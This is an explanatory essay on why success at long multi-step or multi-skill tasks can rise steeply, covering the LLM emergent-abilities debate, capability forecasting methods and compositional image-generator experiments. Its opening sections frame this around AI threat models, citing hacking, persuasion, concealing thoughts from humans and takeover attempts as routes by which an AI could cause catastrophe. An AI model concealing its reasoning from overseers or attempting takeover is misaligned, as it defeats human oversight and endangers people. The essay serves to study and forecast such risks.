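# Sharp jumps in dangerous AI abilities when many steps or skills must all succeed

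## Why success at a whole task can rise faster than any skill it needs

Many of the acts that worry AI safety researchers are long tasks with little room for failure. An AI system that breaks into a company's network has to find a way in, obtain passwords, move from one computer to the next and avoid detection, and a mistake at any point can end the attempt. A requirement that several parts all succeed is called a conjunction. Conjunctions make progress hard to judge because end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task with no partial credit, can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even if the AI improves at each part at a steady rate.

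If AI improves smoothly, will people see weak versions of a dangerous behaviour before they see a competent one? A weak version is a partial, failed or less harmful instance of the behaviour. It is a warning shot if people notice it and recognise it as a sign of worse to come.

Developers who expect to fix problems as they appear rely on early warnings. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, describes a "discontinuous world", in which the only way to prepare for very capable AI is to treat today's weaker systems with exaggerated caution. In a "continuous world", developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds the continuous view, and it releases models one after another partly to learn from their use. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement tips the company towards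 releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If success at a whole task can go from rare to routine within a model generation or two, such evidence will tend to arrive late.

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on the same idea. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general abilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. Their approach can tolerate rare, sudden improvements in a narrow ability, as long as no model goes from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in a single jump. Moderately large jumps worry them less because the main risks they consider involve complex plans, which need reliable performance. When every step of a plan must succeed, a half-reliable AI will usually fail, but its chance of success will rise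 quickly once its reliability at each step is high.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) is gloomier and thinks nobody can count on settling the basic disagreements about AI risk before it is too late to change course. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

### Many steps

Write p for per-step accuracy, the chance that a single step succeeds. The per-step error is then 1 − p. If a task has n steps, if every one of them must succeed, and if success at one has no bearing on the others, the chance of end-to-end success is

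P = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Engineers have long used this kind of product to calculate the reliability of machines whose parts must all work. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies it to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and adds that P is never more than e^(−n(1 − p)). Here n(1 − p) is the expected number of errors in a full run. The chance of success is low while this number is well above one, and rises steeply as the number falls through one.

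Take a task of 32 steps, the length of one simulated network attack that researchers use to test AI models.

| Per-step accuracy (p) | Expected errors in 32 steps | Average steps completed before the first error | End-to-end success (p³²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 19.4% |
| 0.98 | 0.64 | 23.3 | 52.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.32 | 27.2 | 72.5% |

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability P = pⁿ. For 32 steps, raising p from 90% to 99% raises P by 69 points, from about 3% to 72%. A relative gain of 1% in p raises P by about n%, because the derivative of pⁿ is npⁿ⁻¹, which is n/p times pⁿ. For 32 steps this rule gives a 32% gain, but with compounding the actual gain is 37%.

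But a 37% increase in a very low success rate is still a small increase. An AI that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step has improved a lot, yet it still completes a 32-step task less than once in a thousand attempts. Until per-step accuracy reaches about 89%, each extra point adds less than a point to the success rate for the whole task. At 90%, an extra point adds about 1.2 points, and at 99% it adds about 23.

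The table's third column is the most relevant to weak versions. An AI with 90% per-step accuracy almost never finishes the task, but on average it completes nearly nine steps before making an error, and that number grows gradually as p improves. People can therefore observe partial attempts long before full success is common, provided that the AI makes such attempts and somebody counts the steps. The argument about takeover attempts depends on the separate question of whether an AI that expected to fail would try at all.

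### Several different skills

A dangerous act may also need several kinds of ability at once. Irving thinks that an AI system could kill everyone with just four, which *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists as hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. Abilities of this sort are component skills. If a task needs three of them, and they succeed or fail independently, then

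P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If all three skills rise together from 30% to 90%, end-to-end success rises from 2.7% to 73%, a 27-fold increase against a threefold increase in each skill. The effect is much milder in percentage points, since a 60-point gain in every skill adds 70 points to end-to-end success. With four skills, success rises from 0.8% to 66%. When all the skills or steps improve together, a one-point gain in each adds at most three points to end-to-end success for three skills and at most 32 for 32 steps, so a few skills steepen the curve far less than a long chain of steps does.

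Real tasks combine many steps with multiple skills. Hacking is itself a chain of steps, and if an AI must use a skill correctly twenty times, that skill's success rate is multiplied in twenty times when calculating the chance of completing the whole task. Success at a task that needs only a few skills can therefore still rise steeply if some of them are used repeatedly.

Skills need not improve together, either. Suppose a task needs three skills, two of which are already at 99% while the third rises from 30% to 90%. Success at the whole task then rises from 29% to 88%. Each point gained on the weakest skill adds 0.98 of a point to success at the whole task, so the whole task improves no faster than that skill does. Anyone who tests that skill by itself will see how fast the danger is growing, but it is hard to know which skill to test. While the weakest skill is near zero, the others can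 go from poor to excellent without visibly changing success at the whole task.

Shah and colleagues argue that if a model's performance spikes on one ability, other abilities will probably become the bottleneck in real tasks and limit the risk. This holds when the ability that spiked was not already the bottleneck. When it was, nearly all of the gain carries over to the whole task, as would happen if the third skill in the example rose from 30% to 90% between one model and the next. A jump in one narrow skill can therefore have a broad effect, which could be predicted only by knowing how well the model performs on the other skills.

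### What the equation takes for granted

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses pⁿ as an illustration and states two assumptions behind it. Each step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and the AI never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. In the paper's own experiments, however, the per-step error of many models rose as the task went on. A further assumption, usually unstated, is that the AI sticks to one way of doing the task.

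Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently can make estimates of whole-task success too low as well as too high. For example, an AI might average 95% per step because half its runs are on easy networks, where it never errs, and half are on hard ones, where it gets 90% of steps right. It would complete about 52% of 32-step tasks, because its errors are all in the hard runs and every easy run succeeds. If every step in every run had a 95% chance of success, it would complete only about 19%.

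*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long sequences of dependent requests to software services, found that agents completed long chains more often than their pass rates on single segments would predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments tested one at a time. If success on each segment were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across the models tested, multiplying the single-segment pass rates gave accurate predictions for chains of two segments but predictions 33 percentage points too low for chains of 20. Grading probably explains some of that gap, because a chain can pass without meeting every check applied to the single segments. According to the paper, genuine competence plausibly explains some of it too, but the split is unclear, so the result is better evidence against independence than for any particular alternative to it.

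*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in long, repetitive prediction tasks, accuracy over a whole sequence fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, and dropped sharply past a characteristic length. Earlier steps were making later ones less accurate. When this happens, end-to-end success stays low until single steps are very close to perfect, then rises more sharply than pⁿ, the success rate for n independent steps that each succeed with probability p.

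How fast success at a whole task rises depends on how difficulty is spread across its steps. An AI that succeeds 98% of the time at each of 32 independent steps completes the whole task 52% of the time. If 31 of the steps are certain and one succeeds 36% of the time, average accuracy is still 98%, but end-to-end success is 36% and rises exactly as fast as the AI improves at the one hard step.

The assumption of no recovery is probably the least realistic for a capable agent. An AI with 95% per-step accuracy that notices and repairs four out of five of its errors has an effective error rate of 1% per step. This raises its success on 32 steps from 19% to 72%, even though its per-step accuracy, p, is unchanged. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an extreme case of error correction. Its system, MAKER, had copies of a model vote on each move and solved a version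 of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. Without correction, even a 50% chance of completing a million steps requires a per-step error rate of about one in 1.4 million. The puzzle suits this approach unusually well because the researchers put the strategy in every agent's prompt, and per-step error stayed stable as they added disks.

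*Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint. In situations that an expert had reached, the model matched the expert's action 72.1% of the time. When it acted by itself, making roughly 30 decisions per episode, it succeeded in only 9.4% of episodes. The paper attributes this to compounding error and a training method that never taught the model to recover. The formula pⁿ correctly predicts that whole-task success will be lower than per-step accuracy, but 0.721 to the thirtieth power is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower than the actual result. Presumably many departures from the expert's choice did no harm, so they don't count as failed steps in the formula.

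An attacker can also recover from a failure by starting again. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, twenty independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, as long as failure has no consequences for the attacker.

Success can also rise without any gain in accuracy per step if the AI finds a way to do the task in fewer steps. At 90% accuracy per step, a 32-step route succeeds 3% of the time and an eight-step route 43%. A new way of prompting a model, or new software around it, could suddenly shorten the route. Shah and colleagues single out the case where outsiders discover such a technique and it works on a model the public already uses, because many people would at once have abilities that no safety test had covered. Of all the ways pⁿ can fail, this one seems most likely to produce a real jump, because an AI has either found the shorter route or it hasn't.

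### Steep, discontinuous and unpredictable

Without such a change of route, pⁿ does not jump. It rises steeply when n is large, so a small increase in p can raise it a lot, but it still passes through every value in between.

How steep the rise in success looks depends on what one plots it against. Suppose a developer halves the per-step error with each new model, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Success on a 32-step task then goes from 3% to 19%, 44% and 67%. This is fast, but anyone who tests every model will see the middle values. A task ten times as long goes through almost the same sequence three or four halvings later, so on this schedule extra steps delay the rise but don't make it happen over fewer models.

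Smooth growth can appear discontinuous when there are large gaps between tests, as Shah and colleagues note of cases where researchers have only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of computing power. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. By this definition, the same advance can be a discontinuity for a forecaster who extrapolates end-to-end success from a row of near-zero scores but not for one who extrapolates per-step accuracy. AI Impacts found no convincing argument for expecting a large discontinuity in AI beyond the very low base rate for all technologies, though it regards the question as open.

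How sharp a jump looks also depends on what progress is measured against. The essay *Continuity Assumptions*, which cautions that "continuity does not imply safety", separates continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning effort. It gives the example of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose jump looks smaller when plotted against effort instead of date. Shah and colleagues likewise assume continuity only relative to inputs, and they allow that automated research could make those inputs grow very fast. The rise from 3% to 67% could then take only a few months, even without a discontinuity.

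Steepness and unpredictability are different properties, but the long dispute over sudden abilities in language models has often conflated them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition of "emergent" abilities that combines sharpness with unpredictability, and argues that defining emergence by failed extrapolation wrongly implies that only unpredictable abilities count. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures height can still forecast roughly when that rise will happen. Similarly, an evaluator who knows the steps of a task and the AI's accuracy at each can forecast a steep rise in success at the whole task.

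Barak doubts that evaluators will often be in that position. Many real tasks have no known breakdown into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has seen an AI solve them. Even with the right list of steps, small errors in measuring per-step accuracy lead to large errors in forecasting success at the whole task. An evaluator who knows only that per-step accuracy is between 96% and 98% can only forecast a success rate between 27% and 52% on a 32-step task.

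## Multi-digit arithmetic and the dispute over sudden abilities

A sum such as 4,127 + 5,986 is a small example of a task in which every part must be right, since a language model that gets four of the answer's five digits correct still has the wrong answer. In 2022, arithmetic became the standard example of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Researchers have disagreed since about how much of the suddenness comes from the models and how much from how people score them.

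### The reports of 2022

Much of the evidence came from BIG-bench (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 204 tasks that some 450 researchers compiled to test language models. *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) reports that scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. Srivastava and colleagues called this "breakthrough" behaviour and noticed that it often occurred on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle scoring that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

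Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their first example was a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. GPT-3's score then jumped at 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and LaMDA's at 68 billion. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describe GPT-3's score on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, so that score would have shown no progress over a 130-fold increase in size.

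Longer sums needed larger models, as one would expect when every step must be right. GPT-3 could add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion parameters, but the thresholds are rough because there was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion. The thresholds also differed between model families. Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which much larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and the way PaLM splits numbers into digits may be among the reasons.

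They also considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. They wrote that exact-match scoring of a long answer may make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six BIG-bench tasks they measured cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers. They also could not use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

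### How exact-match scoring produces a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the suspicion about scoring into predictions. A model's loss on a single token, which is a word, part of a word or a few digits, tends to fall smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power of the number of parameters. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model writes a given token correctly with probability p = e^(−ℓ), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls.

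Under exact-match scoring, each of the answer's L tokens is a step that must succeed, so the chance of credit is roughly

P ≈ pᴸ = e^(−Lℓ)

Token edit distance is a more lenient score. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the model's answer, and it averages about L(1 − p). Halving the per-token error therefore halves the average edit distance, whatever the length of the answer.

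The table shows both scores for five hypothetical models on five-token answers. Each model has half the loss per token of the one before.

| Model | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 9% | 0.0006% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 30% | 0.25% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 0.7 |

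On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero on exact match. The second is hundreds of times more likely than the first to get a question right, but the test is too short to show the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues list this as a second cause of apparent jumps. Their third is that researchers test too few large models to see the middle of the curve.

They checked the argument on the four GPT-3 models that the public could then query, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, performance rose abruptly with model size when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did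 better than chance on exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts.

The small models' non-zero scores are the most convincing part of this. The smoothness is harder to judge from four models, because the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. Edit distance is also a loose measure of arithmetic skill. The answer to 100 + 278 is 378. The wrong answers 376 and 978 each have one incorrect digit, but the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. A model could reduce its edit distance just by learning how many digits an answer should have.

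Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed the scores used in BIG-bench. They looked for possible emergence by dividing the total rise in a score across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. Scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 50 would give 50 on this measure, while a steady climb from 0 to 50 over five models would give 4. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scores showed possible emergence. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 scores. Two of those 4, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and no credit otherwise.

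The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-bench tasks use those two scores, because most jumps would then appear under them anyway. A more direct test kept the tasks and the model the same and changed only the score. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option. This result is relevant to Wei and colleagues' objection about classification tasks. A multiple-choice question has only one step, so a threshold can produce a jump even when a task doesn't require several steps to succeed.

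The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. They trained networks to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose smoothly with network size. When they gave credit only for getting a whole set of characters right, an "emergent" ability appeared. This shows that a choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in the literature. The paper explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities.

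### When only the whole answer counts

According to Quanta Magazine, Wei replied that the earlier findings were sound because only the right answer matters in arithmetic. This seems correct for a dangerous act in which every step must succeed, because the harm depends on the exact-match score in the table, even if the scores in the other columns change smoothly.

Counting wrong tokens can make the harm easier to foresee. The first three models in the table scored 0%, 0% and 5%, and those scores alone give little basis for a forecast. Someone who had also counted wrong tokens could work out the loss per token, see it halve each time, and calculate that the fifth model would succeed about 47% of the time. On this reading, Wei and Schaeffer are both largely right about arithmetic, because the rise in correct answers was steep but foreseeable.

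The calculation works because a sum has one correct answer of known length. Most tasks that matter for safety do not have such an answer. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when, so in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Barak made the related point in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that even a precise forecast of a larger model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will solve.

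### Measuring success rates close to zero

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing score and tried to measure it more finely. They objected that a smoother score gives too little information about the result people care about. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question repeatedly until it succeeds r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With enough computing power, this can in principle detect any rate above zero, but the researchers set r at 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 100,000 attempts.

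Such small values of r save computing power but make the estimates rough. If a model's true success rate is one in a thousand, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about seven in a thousand, because lucky early successes pull the average up. Stopping at the second success lowers the average to about two in a thousand.

The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text, with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. On several tasks they fitted the curve

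P = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. It is the same curve that Schaeffer and colleagues had derived for exact-match scores. Hu and colleagues fitted it to the six smaller models and forecast the success rate of the largest. Their more refined version used a separate curve for each question, because easy questions reach high success rates while hard ones are still near zero. Where the small models had almost never solved a question, they used the loss on the correct answer to help with the estimate.

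| Test | Training data | Actual success rate, 2.4 billion parameters | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's summary gives only the 0.05% figure, which is the best of the four and probably partly luck. With one curve for each whole test, the errors ranged from 9% to 21%. The largest model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit, and it still failed at least 94% of the time on every test. The experiment therefore covers the low part of the curve, before the steep rise. It usefully shows that models can make measurable progress while still scoring zero on an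 ordinary test, but it does not test a forecast of the steep part.

### Can several steps explain the sharpest rises?

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must learn an unusual rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. They argued that the need for several steps could not be the cause.

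Under the formula, −log P falls by a constant factor every time a model's size doubles. If a task has several steps, their success rates multiply, so their values of −log P add up. Suppose each step follows the formula at its own speed. The total falls quickly at first because the values for the fast-improving steps are shrinking. Later, the slowest step makes up most of the total, so the total falls by a smaller factor with each doubling. Improvement measured this way can therefore slow down but never accelerate. If all the steps improve at the same speed, the rate stays constant.

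The mathematics is right, but the conclusion applies only to acceleration in −log P, not to how steeply the success rate rises. Suppose a task has two steps, with −log P of 10 and 1 in the smallest model, and each tenfold increase in size divides the first by ten and the second by two. The totals are then 11, 1.5, 0.35 and 0.135, which is slowing growth by Hu and colleagues' definition. The corresponding success rates are 0.002%, 22%, 70% and 87%, and anyone watching them would call the first increase a sudden jump.

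Their standard formula also requires every token in an answer to be correct, since they derive it by multiplying the tokens' probabilities. They rule out that multiplying steps together adds acceleration beyond that formula, provided that each step follows the formula and the steps do not affect one another. The whole task can still accelerate if a single step accelerates or if success at one step makes the next easier.

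Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several internal mechanisms ("circuits") for the same task, and that it succeeds if the best of them does. As the model grows, a mechanism that starts badly but improves fast can overtake one that starts well, and performance then improves faster. This resembles an attacker finding a better route to the same goal. The evidence is weak because each task had 20 questions, and a curve with two mechanisms has more adjustable constants than the standard one, so its closer fit is unsurprising. Hu and colleagues describe their own validation as superficial.

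### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Later experiments found jumps that remain even when the score is changed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied addition again in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models on numbers of up to 35 digits, with aids such as writing the answer backwards, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

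The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese language models, after resetting part of the smallest model 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. In one group, accuracy was near zero because the models had not learned to answer in the required format. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against both camps, because the jump remained under a smoother score and did not occur at a fixed model size. A developer who trains one very large model sees only one outcome from such a distribution, so the best possible forecast may be a probability that the model will have the ability. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of frontier models to check that probability.

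*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same randomness during training. In models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size, abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier parts of a text to draw on for the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites work by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's training loss passed a tipping point, and the tipping point remained even with continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all of them. That seems a fair verdict on the original dispute, since the scoring explanation holds up well for GPT-3's arithmetic but has failed as a general theory of sudden abilities.

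### Forecasting from smaller models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since turned to the more practical problem of how well developers can predict a large model's performance from small ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped, got worse with scale, changed direction, or showed no clear trend. Their criterion was strict. They counted a task as predictable only if its score was close to a straight-line function of a transformed loss, so an S-shaped rise would fail. But they also found that the same task could show different trends in different studies. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer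 choices.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple were more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and forecast accuracy on 12 tests directly from training compute. They used a curve of the same shape as Hu's, with compute in place of the number of parameters. Their forecasts were off by an average of about 2 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used to fit the curve. Predicting a smoother score first and then converting it to accuracy roughly tripled the error, because mistakes in the first stage carried over into the second. Forecasting end-to-end success from a smoother score could run into the same problem.

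However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance. They report that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. A developer can use their method to predict how fast an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to make forecasts and cut the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points. It too relies partly on a model's earlier accuracy, so it would have little information to use if that accuracy had long stayed at zero. The loss on the correct answer does change while accuracy is zero, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that predicting such losses does not show whether they track the performance people care about.

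*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a way to measure the ability of models that score near zero. The method makes each question easier by a controlled amount, for instance by showing the model the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. When every step must succeed, these hints reduce the number of steps the model has to get right on its own. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time solves 0.6% of problems unaided, but 8% when given the first five steps.

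The researchers found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. Using only small models, they fit one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both help and model size, then used it to predict how a large model would score with no help. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, they used models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same small models was off by 13 points, and still off by 12 when it included models trained with a hundred times more compute.

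That result used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token. The simpler hints also did well. In one family of models, a standard forecast based on the two smallest models was close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

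This is the best evidence so far that developers can predict a rise before it begins, but only one of the five model families was built for this kind of study. In that family, the average error was 3.3 points with several seeds for most model sizes and 10.2 points with one seed per size, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that single runs can mislead. The method also requires a verified solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues tested it on questions that a model answers in a single response, not on long tasks with tools.

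The cost of the alternatives is a strong reason to try hints on long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. If a model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, Hu's method would cost about $3 million to $5 million to observe one success. A hint could instead replay the first part of a successful attack and leave the model to finish it. The researchers propose this for agents in general but have not tried it on safety tests, and it works only if a person or a stronger model has already completed the attack.

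## Image generators that had to combine several concepts

Adding two long numbers takes much the same skill at every digit, but a dangerous act may need several different skills at once. That is harder to study because nobody knows exactly which skills a large model learned from its training data, or when. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, avoided this problem by training very small image generators on pictures of coloured shapes, which let them choose which skills the generators could learn and watch each one develop.

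### Eight combinations, four of them held out

Each picture was 28 pixels square and showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. The generators were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise. Each generator received a code with one digit per attribute instead of a written prompt, so failures could not come from language errors.

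Okawa and colleagues draw the eight possible combinations as the corners of a cube, which they call a concept graph. An edge joins two corners that differ in one attribute. In the main experiment, they trained an image generator on four of the combinations and held out the other four.

| Combinations | Used in training? | Attributes changed from the nearest training example |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle, large red triangle, large blue circle, small red circle | Yes | 0 |
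| Small red triangle, large blue triangle, small blue circle | No | 1 |
| Small blue triangle | No | 2 |

The generator therefore saw triangles, blue objects and small objects in training, but never two of these features in the same picture.

In every epoch (one pass through the 5,000 training pictures), the researchers generated 50 pictures of each combination. Three simple classifiers, which made no mistakes on real pictures, identified the shape, colour and size. A generated picture counted as correct only if all three attributes matched the request.

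When asked for a small blue triangle, the generator got the rough shape and size right by about the 4th epoch. It was still strongly biased towards red at the 10th, presumably because three of the four training combinations were red. Around the 20th epoch, it learned to use blue in combinations one change away from the training set. It started to draw small blue triangles only around the 40th, and did so suddenly. When background colour was added as a fourth attribute, the generator again learned combinations in order of their distance from the training set.

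### What multiplication explains

Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to the way accuracies for shape, size and colour multiply when all three must be right. A picture with the right shape and size but the wrong colour scores two thirds when the attributes are averaged, but zero when all three are required. The average score therefore rose fairly smoothly, while accuracy on whole pictures stayed low and then jumped.

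The experiment supports this only in part. The scoring rule requires all three attributes to be right, so it would hide early progress on shape and size for any generator. Once shape and size are reliable, colour is the only lagging skill, and accuracy on the whole picture equals accuracy on colour. Multiplication explains why early progress doesn't show in the final score, but the jump was sharp because the generator learned colour abruptly.

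The generator's accuracy on colour also varied between combinations. It could colour other new combinations blue about 20 epochs before it could colour a small triangle blue. Multiplying its colour accuracy on those easier combinations by its accuracy on shape and size would therefore have predicted success far too early. The product is correct here if one measures each attribute on the small blue triangle itself, but anyone who can do that can also directly measure how often the generator gets all three attributes right.

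The paper also offers a toy model of learning order. Suppose a task needs n abilities, and at each time step the AI has a chance q of acquiring each ability it still lacks. It never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ

In any single training run, the whole ability appears when the model learns the last component. The table shows how long that takes if q is 10%.

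| Abilities needed (n) | Steps until P reaches 10% | Until 50% | Until 90% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 21 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 15 | 26 | 43 | 28 |
| 100 | 36 | 47 | 65 | 29 |

Measured in time steps, the rise from 10% to 90% takes slightly longer when a task needs more abilities, although Okawa and colleagues say that learning becomes much sharper. Needing more abilities mainly lengthens the flat stretch before the rise, and only slowly, roughly with the logarithm of their number. Success at a task that needs 100 abilities becomes likely only about 20 steps after success at one that needs ten, so an AI that is steadily acquiring basic abilities could gain many combined abilities at around the same time.

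### Training sets that taught the wrong lesson

The same generator could learn every attribute value without learning to combine them. In one experiment, the training set was large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. Every attribute value appeared, but the only small objects were triangles. When Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the generator drew small triangles. Further training on large blue triangles did not fix this, and further training on small circles overwrote what it had already learned. The failure was somewhat arbitrary, because when the researchers mirrored the cube, one version of this training set worked and one version of the ordinary training set failed.

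They also varied the number of examples. The generator learned to change colour after seeing only about ten large blue circles, but it did not learn to change shape unless the number of large red triangles reached a threshold. They suggest that developers who filter harmful material out of training data may not need to remove all of it, if what remains is below such a threshold. This is less reassuring for abilities that, like changing colour, take only about ten examples to learn.

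Results for photographs of faces were similar but messier. The attributes were gender, smiling and hair colour, and combinations appeared in order of distance, with one exception. The classifiers were right 96%, 86% and 95% of the time, so even a perfect generator would have scored only about 78% if the classifiers' errors were independent.

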